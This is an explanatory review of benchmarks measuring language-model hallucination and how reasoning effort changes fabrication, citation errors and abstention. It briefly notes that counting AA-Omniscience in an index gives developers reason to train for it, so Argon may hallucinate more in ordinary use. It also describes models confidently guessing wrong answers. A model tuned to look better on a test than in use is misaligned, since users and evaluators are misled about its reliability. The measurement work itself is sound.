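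Google's Gemini 3 Pro recalled more facts than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was no more cautious. It got many more questions right and fewer wrong, but it guessed slightly more often when it lacked the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro then cut wrong answers from 40% to 22% with almost no change in accuracy, so accuracy figures alone would not show the improvement.

Z AI's models changed in the same way. From GLM-4.6 to GLM-5, both with reasoning on, accuracy stayed at 27% while the hallucination rate fell from 95% to 34%. Together with the Gemini 3.1 Pro results, this is strong evidence that a developer can make a reasoning model guess less without adding to its knowledge or turning reasoning off.

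The hallucination rate of Anthropic's models stayed at around 60% from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, while the share of wrong answers fell from 32% to 22% as accuracy rose. The Fable 5 result may include some answers from the older Claude Opus 4.8, which served as a fallback. Claude Fable 5.1 had the same index as Fable 5 in September but a higher accuracy of 67%, which implies about two more right answers and two more wrong ones per hundred. These differences are within rounding error, but they match Anthropic's own finding that the closely related Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5.

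The lowest hallucination rates provide little evidence about the effect of reasoning. In April, two versions of Grok 4.20 with reasoning on had the lowest rates, at 17% and 22%. In August, the lowest was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a non-reasoning model with about a billion parameters. A model that small probably achieves that rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

### Version 1.1 and the fall to 4%

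In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published. It also corrected questions that were ambiguous or wrong and added new ones.

Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Removing easy questions lowers accuracy even if a model hasn't changed, and most models scored lower on the new version. The effect on hallucination rates is harder to predict. Correcting the reference answers should stop some correct responses from being counted as hallucinations, while harder questions could lead a model either to guess more or to decline to answer more often.

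The grader has also changed, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash and then, in August 2026, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the August update, which also affected three other benchmarks, moved most models by less than a point on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine benchmarks. Results on AA-Omniscience itself could still have changed more, because hallucination rates had a weight of only 4% in the index. A ten-point change in a model's rate would have moved its index score by 0.4 points.

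The new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Carbon has the highest net score (the new name for the index), at 54. Carbon's two numbers imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong. Argon guesses even less than Carbon but also answers fewer questions correctly. Its net score is no higher than 46, so it can't get more than about 48% right.

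Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it gets about 22% of questions wrong and has a hallucination rate of about 69%. Out of every hundred questions, it answers roughly nine more correctly than Carbon does, but also about 17 more incorrectly.

Carbon and Fable 5.1 can be fairly compared because both took the same version of the test. The fall from Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% on the old version to Argon's 4% on the new one is probably too large to be explained by the change of questions, but its exact size isn't meaningful.

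Argon may hallucinate more in ordinary use. Since January 2026, AA-Omniscience has counted towards the Intelligence Index, which gives developers a reason to train for it. A rate of 4% shows that Argon can recognise most of the questions it can't answer when told to look out for them. Artificial Analysis doesn't report the rate without that instruction.

### One man's biography

*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) is a much smaller test in which Martin Monperrus asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements himself. Because he knows his own life, this avoids doubts about the reference answers. He is a software researcher at KTH in Sweden and not widely known, so the question is more like asking about an ordinary professional than about a celebrity. His report refers to 29 models, but its results table has 33 entries, from queries made between April 2025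 and February 2026.

Thirteen models made no errors, including reasoning models such as GPT-5 and o3-mini and non-reasoning ones such as GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's o4-mini made seven errors, while GPT-5 mini made none. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.1 made two errors, Gemini 3 Pro made four, and Grok 4 made nine, including invented awards. The results don't include o3 or any model tested both with and without thinking.

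The improvement from o4-mini to GPT-5 mini fits the larger tests, but differences of a few errors mean little here because each model wrote about only one man in response to one prompt. If a biography contains 15 claims and all are correct, the model's true error rate could still be as high as 18%. The error count also doesn't adjust for length. GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest answer and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote the longest, which was eight times as long, and made at least ten.

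Monperrus also tested whether language models could do the checking, by giving them the biographies and a list of known false statements to look for. Gemini 3 Pro did best, finding 88% of the errors, and 99% of its flags were correct. GPT-5.2 found just as many errors, but 35% of its flags were wrong. This was easier than checking a biography from scratch, since the models were given the false statements in advance.

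## What do independent tests of long answers and supplied documents show?

In independent tests, thinking helped OpenAI's models write long answers with fewer unsupported claims but made no measurable difference for DeepSeek's. Several leading reasoning models did worse than small, fast models at summarizing supplied documents. Hallucination rates in both kinds of test are far higher than those OpenAI reports for its own models, mainly because the testers chose harder material and stricter rules.

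### How HalluHard checks a long answer

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, medical guidelines and published research, and 200 on programming. A typical legal question is whether a court should admit testimony about a mechanic's travel plans on the night before an alleged assault. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. All the papers appeared by 2023, so the models could have seen them in training. Each conversation has three rounds, with another language model writing natural follow-up questions. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text.

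An automatic judge built on GPT-5 mini then extracts the claims that carry a citation and samples up to five from each answer. It looks up each cited source, reads the full text where it can, including PDFs, and checks whether the source exists as cited and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper to support a claim that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper is real, but SimpleQA questions must have answers that don't change over time. A checker that reads only search snippets, as SAFE does, can easily miss this kind of error.

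The judge is strict: it rejected a reference to a physics article because the model gave the pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645, although the human annotators accepted it. It also rejects claims that the source supports only in part. A true statement with a flawed citation therefore counts as a hallucination, so a rate of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of what the model wrote was false. This is one reason the rates are so far above the roughly 1% that OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking on LongFact.

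Two people also annotated about 120 research claims. They agreed on whether a source supported a claim in 92.5% of cases. The judge matched their consensus in 87.9% of cases, and SAFE in 81.8%. The judge is accurate enough to compare models that differ by ten points, but not by one or two.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge flags the whole response if it contains any invented package, installation command or function. The average across the four domains therefore combines three claim-level rates with one response-level rate.

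### Did thinking help?

Fan and colleagues tested three models with thinking off and on. The table shows their results without web search, along with those for Claude and Gemini models that they ran in only one mode:

| Model | Average | Programming | Law | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking off | 71.8% | 50.3% | 52.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 64.8% | 41.2% | 46.9% | 83.8% | 87.3% |
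| GPT-5.2, thinking off | 58.8% | 36.8% | 46.4% | 72.7% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking off | 75.8% | 67.8% | 56.4% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking on | 76.8% | 74.6% | 55.7% | 88.1% | 88.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | 62.5% | 67.1% | 95.7% | 92.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 37.2% | 51.8% | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
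| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% |

GPT-5's 71.8% is its rate with thinking off, so it is not a reasoning model's rate. The fall to 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking reflects both a newer model and the use of thinking. Thinking accounts for 5 to 7 points of the fall and the newer model for 11 to 13, depending on which change comes first.

Thinking lowered the rate in seven of the eight comparisons for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. In the other, GPT-5.2 on medicine, the rate rose by 1.3 points, which is well within the noise. GPT-5 mini judged each model both with and without thinking, so any bias in favor of OpenAI's models should mostly cancel out here, though it could still make those models look better against Claude or Gemini.

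Turning thinking on changed DeepSeek's average by only one point, but in programming the share of its responses containing something invented rose by nearly seven points. The share rose in all four programming languages, most in R (from 60% to 72%) and Python (from 49% to 60%). The two GPT models improved in Scala, R and Elixir but did worse in Python, where the share rose from 29% to 35% for GPT-5 and from 23% to 30% for GPT-5.2. Each of these results rests on only about 150 responses, so no single rise is conclusive. The GPT models may have done worse in Python because they already know its libraries well, which leaves thinking with less to correct, while a longer program gives them more function calls to get wrong.

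Other evidence on reasoning is less favourable. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) compared two models with and without reasoning, and complete fabrications were more common with reasoning in both.

Models also hallucinated more in later turns of the HalluHard conversations, except in programming. On research questions, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers, which suggests that the models were building on their own mistakes. With thinking on, GPT-5 repeated more of its incorrect references, while GPT-5.2 repeated fewer.

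### Longer answers, more errors

On the legal questions, Fan and colleagues also varied how much effort the models put into thinking. The last column below is the hallucination rate multiplied by the number of claims checked:

| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Different sources cited | Claims checked | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 46.4% | 647 | 1,267 | 588 |
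| GPT-5.2, low | 28.8% | 798 | 1,449 | 417 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 33.5% | 882 | 1,472 | 493 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 25.7% | 920 | 1,477 | 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 46.2% | 734 | 1,184 | 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, medium | 44.7% | 895 | 1,389 | 621 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 44.8% | 1,073 | 1,454 | 651 |

For GPT-5.2, nearly all of the benefit came from a small amount of thinking. The rate fell by almost 18 points from no effort to low effort, and by only three more points at high effort. It was higher at medium effort than at low, but this may be chance, because the claims come from just 100 conversations and errors within a conversation tend to occur together. GPT-5.2 Thinking's result in the main table also used medium effort, since that is OpenAI's default.

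About the same share of Opus 4.5's claims were unsupported at high effort as at low, but the model made more claims at high effort, so the judge found 19% more unsupported ones. A lawyer checking every citation would find more bad ones, along with more that were usable.

The real increase is probably larger. The judge checks at most five claims from each answer, or 1,500 per setting, and both models came close to that limit at high effort. An answer with 6 claims and one with 20 each add only five to the table. If Opus 4.5's answers doubled in length and the rate of unsupported claims stayed the same, the number of unsupported claims would double too.

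The *HalluHard* website says that stronger reasoning can increase the risk of hallucination by producing longer responses with more claims. This is true of the number of errors in an answer, but the sampling removes most of the effect of length from the published rate. Length could therefore explain a higher rate only if the extra claims were less reliable than the others, as Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-4o's longer biographies. Opus 4.5's rate stayed flat as effort increased, so either its extra claims were no less reliable or better thinking offset their lower reliability.

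### With web search

Web search lowered the average hallucination rate from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 60.0% to 30.2% for Opus 4.5, reversing their ranking. The HalluHard website lists both models at about 30% with search, which is too low for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

Search didn't help in every field. With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucination rate rose slightly in law (from 33.5% to 35.6%), as did Opus 4.5's in programming (from 25.7% to 29.0%). The gains come mostly from research and medicine, where Opus 4.5's rates fell by more than 50 percentage points.

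For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong. Subtracting that from the overall rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

| Research questions | Reference wrong or invented | Real source, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
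| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of GPT-5.2's bad references but barely reduced its misdescriptions of real sources. Misdescriptions are arguably more dangerous, because a reader who clicks the link finds a real paper on the right subject. For Opus 4.5, search halved them. However, Fan and colleagues noticed that Claude cites encyclopedic pages much more often, while GPT more often retrieves research papers, many of them PDFs that the models can't open from the search results. Claude's advantage may therefore come as much from choosing sources it could read as from describing them more carefully.

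### The test of GPT-5's citations

In September 2025, Nature's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* reported a simpler test of references. According to the passage reproduced in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, the AI researcher Akari Asai found that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong. It fabricated or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o, which would have got about 78% wrong if both models gave the same number.

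This is a clear improvement on an older non-reasoning model, and a larger one than OpenAI's own closed-book LongFact results suggest, where gpt-5-thinking and GPT-4o scored about the same. But it can't be attributed to reasoning, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways. HalluHard is a better guide to the effect of reasoning. On its research questions, thinking improved each GPT model by only about four points.

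The 39% is less surprising given that a citation's authors, title, journal, year and page numbers all have to be right. A model that gets each of these five details right 90% of the time, independently, will still get 41% of its citations wrong. "Fabricated or muddled" also covers both papers that don't exist and real papers cited with the wrong year, an error readers can correct much more easily. In HalluHard, the rates of wrong or invented references without search were similar, at 28% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 39% for Opus 4.5.

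### Vectara's summaries

Vectara, a company that sells AI search and hallucination-detection software to businesses, has run a public leaderboard of grounded summaries since 2023. Each model summarizes a set of articles, and a detector scores each summary from 0 to 1 on how well the article supports it. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The hallucination rate is the share of hallucinated summaries among those the model agreed to write, so it is a response-level rate.

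By 2025 Vectara's original test had become too easy to separate the best models. In August, TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported hallucination rates of 1.4% for GPT-5, 1.49% for GPT-4o, 2.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% for Grok 4. Late that year Vectara replaced the test's 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are difficult, including a passage from a chip manual on how the voltage on certain pins determines the boot sequence. The new instructions limit the summary to a fifth of the article's length and include "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge."

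The rates rose sharply. GPT-5's rate was above 10%, at least seven times its rate on the old test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b also exceeded 10%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that by default doesn't reason before answering, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Models from Mistral and IBM, along with DeepSeek V3.2, had slightly higher rates than Flash-Lite.

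With so many articles, chance would shift a 10% rate by only about a third of a percentage point, so these gaps reflect real differences in what the detector flags. They are still weak evidence about reasoning, because even Gemini 3 Pro and Flash-Lite, which come from the same company, differ in size and generation as well as in thinking.

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek V3, the non-reasoning model it was built on, allow a closer comparison on the old articles. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reports rates of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3. Vectara graded the summaries with its own detector and with a panel of three language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the comparison doesn't depend only on a product that Vectara sells. But R1's training changed more than its ability to reason, and the penalty for reasoning that appeared with R1 was gone by August 2025, at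 least on easy articles, since GPT-5's rate on the same leaderboard was no higher than GPT-4o's.

Vectara records the average length of each model's summaries but doesn't adjust the hallucination rate for it, so differences in length could explain some of the gaps. For length to explain all of them, with every model making errors at the same rate per claim, R1's summaries would need nearly four times as many claims as V3's, and Gemini 3 Pro's more than four times as many as Flash-Lite's. That is possible but unlikely, especially on the new test, which limits summary length.

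### Fabrication, or help that nobody asked for?

In Vectara's *Why does DeepSeek R1 hallucinate so much?*, Chenyu Xu and Ofer Mendelevitch examined what R1 added when it summarized articles. One article contained little more than the name of a television show, *Weekly Idol*, and its two hosts. R1 described it as a South Korean show, which is true and which many readers would welcome, but the article doesn't mention South Korea. Xu and Mendelevitch call such additions "benign" hallucinations and found many of them in R1's summaries. They suggest that R1 is "overhelping", and doubt that reasoning is the main cause of its high hallucination rate.

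This explanation is plausible, but at least 73% of R1's hallucinated summaries would have to contain only benign additions to bring R1 down to V3's overall rate. If half of them did, about 7% of R1's summaries would still have misled readers. That is nearly twice V3's overall rate, even if none of V3's hallucinations were benign.

The new leaderboard doesn't allow this separation, because the detector's score doesn't distinguish true additions from false ones. Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% could consist mostly of harmless background or mostly of invented figures. The detector's mistakes make this harder. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Vectara researchers acknowledge that identifying hallucinations accurately is still difficult for both specialised detectors and language-model judges.

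Whether a model may add information also depends on the task. Vectara's new instructions forbid inference, even when the conclusion follows from the article. Fan and colleagues object that such tests also depend on instruction-following, and may not cleanly measure a model's tendency to hallucinate. They have a point about *Weekly Idol*. But suppose a hospital asks for a summary of its old dosing protocol and the model silently substitutes the current dose. Although the new dose is medically correct, the summary misstates the protocol and would badly mislead a reader auditing past treatment. Vectara's strict rule is right for such uses, even if it makes "hallucination rate" a poor name for the result.

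### Why short questions can give a different answer

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate in the first AA-Omniscience results, at 26%, but one of the highest in HalluHard, at 79.5%. Haiku can decline to answer a short question. Declining is much less natural when a user asks it to explain a medical guideline and cite the source at every step, and the explanation requires dozens of details that Haiku would probably have declined to give one by one. Gemini 3 Pro guessed on nearly every AA-Omniscience question that it couldn't answer, but had one of the lower rates in HalluHard, presumably because it has more knowledge and HalluHard gives no special credit for abstaining.

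Fan and colleagues saw a similar effect in their own experiment with 350 short questions, which drew far more abstentions than the long conversations. The models usually recognised that invented artworks and papers didn't exist. They did worse on real but obscure ones, such as a painting by a little-known artist in a local gallery. Fan and colleagues suspect that a few traces of such facts in the training data lead the models to guess. A test that uses invented names will therefore make the same model look more careful than one that uses obscure real names.

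Thinking made GPT-5.2 abstain more on these short questions and DeepSeek's model abstain less. The effects were reversed on AA-Omniscience, where GPT-5.2 ran at its highest effort instead of medium. So even two tests of short questions can disagree about the direction of the effect in a single model, and a long-form test also differs in length, citations and the freedom to choose what to write about.

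Knowledge can hurt a model working from a supplied document, because a model that knows a lot has more to add, and every addition counts against it on Vectara's test. If that is why reasoning models do badly there, they should do better when outside knowledge is useless. *HalluWorld* comes close to checking this, since its models have to describe a made-up world. On the hardest part of its grid-world test, o3, which did so badly on questions about real people, had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 15.5%. Thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate there from 19.5% to 17.8%, and Sonnet 4.6's from 20.0% to 17.9%.

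A broader test also suggests that reasoning models are not generally weak at working with supplied text. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* ranked 37 models on how well they avoided factual errors and stayed consistent with the context they were given. GPT-5 Thinking came first, ahead of all 20 general-purpose models.

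## Does the same model fabricate more when it thinks, or thinks longer?

Turning thinking on usually doesn't make a model fabricate more, and often makes it fabricate less. Making it think longer is riskier because, on factual questions, the extra thinking adds few right answers and, in several models, many wrong ones.

Testing one model at two thinking settings holds its size, training data and weights fixed, but it can't reveal a habit of guessing that the model learned in reasoning training and keeps even with thinking off.

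The off switch is also imperfect. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens on math competition problems with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with it on. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), six models with thinking off kept more of their visible reasoning on open-ended questions than on yes-or-no ones. If some reasoning continues in the "off" setting, the measured effect of thinking will be too small.

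### Thinking longer about questions of fact

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied how long reasoning models think. The first version, from September 2025, covered 12 models and two benchmarks. The current version covers 14 models and three benchmarks: SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric and FRAMES. FRAMES questions require combining facts, such as naming the Pink Floyd album released in the year Picasso died. All the tests were closed-book. The researchers raised the effort setting or thinking budget where the developer offered one, and otherwise added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop thinking. They told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise say "I don't know".

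More thinking did not reliably raise accuracy. o4-mini's accuracy barely changed when it wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained over six points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but mainly because the smallest budget had cut their reasoning off midway.

Error rates changed much more. From low to high effort, the error rate on SimpleQA rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, but fell by 4 points for Grok-3 mini.

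To see why, Zhao and colleagues looked at questions where a model hallucinated at one effort level but not the other. On the SimpleQA questions where Grok-3 mini stopped hallucinating, it abstained in 93.1% of cases and answered correctly in 6.9%. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the hallucinations that appeared with longer thinking were on questions it had declined at low effort, and the other 5% were on questions it had answered correctly.

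A model's error rate is its answer rate minus its accuracy, so

$$\Delta\,\text{error rate} = \Delta\,\text{answer rate} - \Delta\,\text{accuracy}.$$

If accuracy stays flat, every extra attempt is an extra error.

### Thinking on against thinking off

Zhao and colleagues also compared six models with thinking off, or at GPT-5's "minimal" setting, and with a modest amount of thinking. These are the results on SimpleQA, with thinking off and then on:

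| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% |

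Thinking reduced wrong answers in four of the six models here. On FRAMES, it also reduced them in four of the six, and it raised accuracy in all six. Claude Sonnet 4's rise in wrong answers is hard to interpret because the prompt used with thinking on also included an instruction to use all of its thinking tokens.

The benefit can disappear at higher effort. GPT-5's error rate fell from 24.5% with almost no thinking to 14.9% at low effort, but the 9-point rise from low to high effort would bring it back to about 24%. At high effort, however, GPT-5 gets around twice as many questions right as it did with almost no thinking. Whether thinking "causes" hallucination in GPT-5 therefore depends on which two settings one compares and on how harmful a wrong answer is.

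Instructions can affect the error rate more than whether a model thinks or how long it thinks. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B's error rate was 30% in the table, where it was advised to abstain when unsure, and above 90% without that advice.

More computation doesn't always lead to more guesses. When Zhao and colleagues had models answer each question 15 times and took the majority vote, error rates fell in all five models they tried, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini. Most of that drop again came from abstentions. The extra guesses seem to come from extending a single line of thought, which isn't checked against a second attempt.

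### How a doubtful answer becomes a confident one

An example from gpt-oss-20b's reasoning traces shows how this can happen. Asked when a researcher had received recognition from AAAI, an association for AI research, the model considered a few possibilities at low effort and abstained. At high effort, it wrote "maybe in 2005", then proposed checking the man's CV and mentioned a list of fellows on AAAI's website, although it couldn't open either. It later wrote "I am fairly sure it's 2005". Its answer was wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

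They also report that on SimpleQA the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. The high-effort traces were over eight times as long on average, so the model probably still wrote more before first mentioning the wrong answer at high effort than at low effort. But it wrote most of the long trace after that first mention, and it kept coming back to the wrong answer. That fits confirmation bias, but it would also happen if the model had no other candidate. All of these traces come from one fairly small model.

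Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed more with a larger token budget for a simpler reason: it was already inclined to guess, but the smaller budget cut off its reasoning first. Asked for the amount of a bond that Jeffrey Epstein posted in 2006, it planned how to find the figure, ran out of its 256 tokens and answered "I don't know". With 512 tokens, it finished its reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer.

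### How thinking helps a model remember

Thinking can help a model answer a question like "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?", even though there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) propose that writing out thoughts helps a model retrieve facts it has stored but can't reach directly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on two benchmarks with reasoning on and off, drawing up to 100 answers per question. Reasoning raised the chance that at least one answer was right for every model on both benchmarks, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

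Part of the gain comes from computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 20.6% to 26.2%, not far below the 27.9% reported with ordinary reasoning. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length matters, not just the switch to thinking mode. The benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

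The content of the thoughts also helps, an effect the researchers call factual priming. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered wrongly without reasoning but correctly when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. The researchers then extracted the facts from such traces, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. The facts alone recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

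But a model can also prime itself with false facts. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each trace against web searches. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Harder questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but some of the gap remained when they compared traces for the same question. They did not test the effect of inserting false facts, so the evidence only suggests that false facts cause wrong answers. This effect could plausibly explain how gpt-oss-20b arrived at 2005.

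*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Thinking to Recall*, measured how many facts models have stored but can't recall without thinking. It tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could complete it when given the text that precedes it in the article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. In models built for thinking, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but couldn't be recalled without it, and at most 20% of those that weren't stored. The gains were largest for obscure facts, where direct recall is weakest.

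*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* compares answers to individual trivia questions with and without thinking. Thinking corrected 11.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers and changed 7.5% from right to wrong. For Qwen3-32B, the largest Qwen3 model tested, the shares were 10.2% and 6.3%. Some answers would also change between two runs in the same mode, and these figures don't separate those changes from the effect of thinking.

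No amount of thinking can recover a fact that the model never stored. Zhao and colleagues prove this for facts that can't be inferred from anything else, such as a stranger's birthday. Suppose a question has *m* equally likely answers, *A* is the correct one, *p̂* is the trained model and *R̂* is its response after any amount of thinking. Then

$$\Pr[\hat R = A] \;\leq\; \frac{\log 2 + I(\hat p; A)}{\log m},$$

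where *I* measures how much information the model holds about the answer. If it holds none and there are 365 possible birthdays, it will give the right one at most 12% of the time. The bound counts abstentions as failures, so it doesn't predict whether the model will guess or admit that it doesn't know.

In a test of GPT-5 mini on questions that require hard-to-find web pages, the effect of more thinking depended on whether the model had a search tool. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut errors from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without it, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the error rate by over 10 percentage points.

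### Worlds in which every fact is known

Tests of real-world knowledge can't show exactly what a model has stored, and their reference answers are sometimes wrong. *HalluWorld* avoids both problems by giving the model a description of a small world and asking about it. A program runs the world, so it also knows the right answer. There are three kinds: grids of rooms with keys, floods and fires; chess positions; and long records of someone working at a computer's command line. These are the hallucination rates with thinking off and at medium effort:

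| World | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid rooms | 4.8% → 5.0% | 7.2% → 7.7% |
| Chess | 48.3% → 0.3% | 39.7% → 19.8% |
| Command line | 13.6% → 5.9% | 20.8% → 17.8% |

In the grid rooms, GPT-5.5 stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% at every effort tested, and Sonnet 4.6 between 7.7% and 8.1% whenever it thought. The large gains in chess are weak evidence about honesty, because many of the chess questions have yes-or-no answers, and a model with no room to calculate gets about half of those wrong by chance. Models without thinking also had only 256 tokens for their answers by default, while thinking models had about 16,000 tokens to think with.

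Sonnet's small rise in the grid rooms comes mostly from causal questions, such as which tiles a flood will have covered by a later step. Its rate on these questions rose from 19.7% without thinking to 24.0% at medium effort and 27.1% at maximum, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. *HalluWorld* suggests that simulating the future gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states.

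This increase doesn't appear across all the causal levels. Six of the nine are in the benchmark's list of its hardest cases, and on those six, thinking slightly lowered the average error rate for both Claude models. If each level has roughly the same number of questions, the entire increase must come from the other three, where both models went from almost no errors to about 16%. Thinking does seem to make the Claude models err more on those three, which involve a flood, a fire and a choice between paths, but three hand-built puzzles are weak evidence for a general rule about causal reasoning.

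Many of these mistakes are also miscalculations, not fabrications. The closest test of fabrication is the set of questions that can't be answered from the evidence given, where the correct response is to say so. In the grid rooms, both models got nearly all of these right in every setting. In the command-line records, GPT-5.5 wrongly claimed to know the answer to 19% of them without thinking, 23% at medium effort and 16% at high effort. *HalluWorld* interprets this as reasoning interfering with abstention, but the differences could easily be noise, because there were only a little over 100 such questions and each one moves the rate by about a percentage point.

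### Things that do not exist

*PhantomBench* removes recall as a factor by asking models about more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", made by recombining parts of real ones. The researchers discarded any that appeared in a collection of web pages, books and papers with over two trillion tokens. They asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. A response counts as a hallucination unless the model abstains or points out that the thing doesn't exist.

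Averaged over the four questions and over terms and names, the two models that the benchmark classes as reasoning models had fabrication rates of 49% (gpt-oss-20b at low effort) and 47% (a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1). Four of the six main non-reasoning models were at 15% or below. The comparison is loose, though, because Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, had the highest rate at 71%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which does reason but is listed separately, was at 23%.

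gpt-oss-20b usually recognised the inventions when asked about them directly. At low effort, it accepted only about 4% of them as real. Asked where the same things came from, it gave an answer in 73% of cases for terms and 80% for names. It mostly had the means to spot the false premise and didn't use them.

More thinking helped on *PhantomBench*. At medium effort, gpt-oss-20b's average fabrication rate fell from 49% to 36%, excluding responses in which the model never reached a final answer. The same model made far more errors on SimpleQA as its effort increased. One likely reason for the difference is that the SimpleQA prompt told the model to abstain unless sure, so the main effect longer thinking could have was to turn abstentions into answers. On *PhantomBench* it was already answering about half of the questions, and thinking gave it a chance to recognize the subject as unfamiliar.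 SimpleQA's questions are also about real people and events, which give a model plausible candidates for an answer.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), a newer benchmark, suggests that some of the improvement on invented things may not come from caution. It asks 300 questions about real features of the video game Minecraft that documentation covered only after March 2025. A model trained earlier can't know about them and should say so. In tests of 13 models with no documents to consult, turning thinking on significantly lowered the rate of correct abstention in eight, by 14 points on average, and raised it in none.

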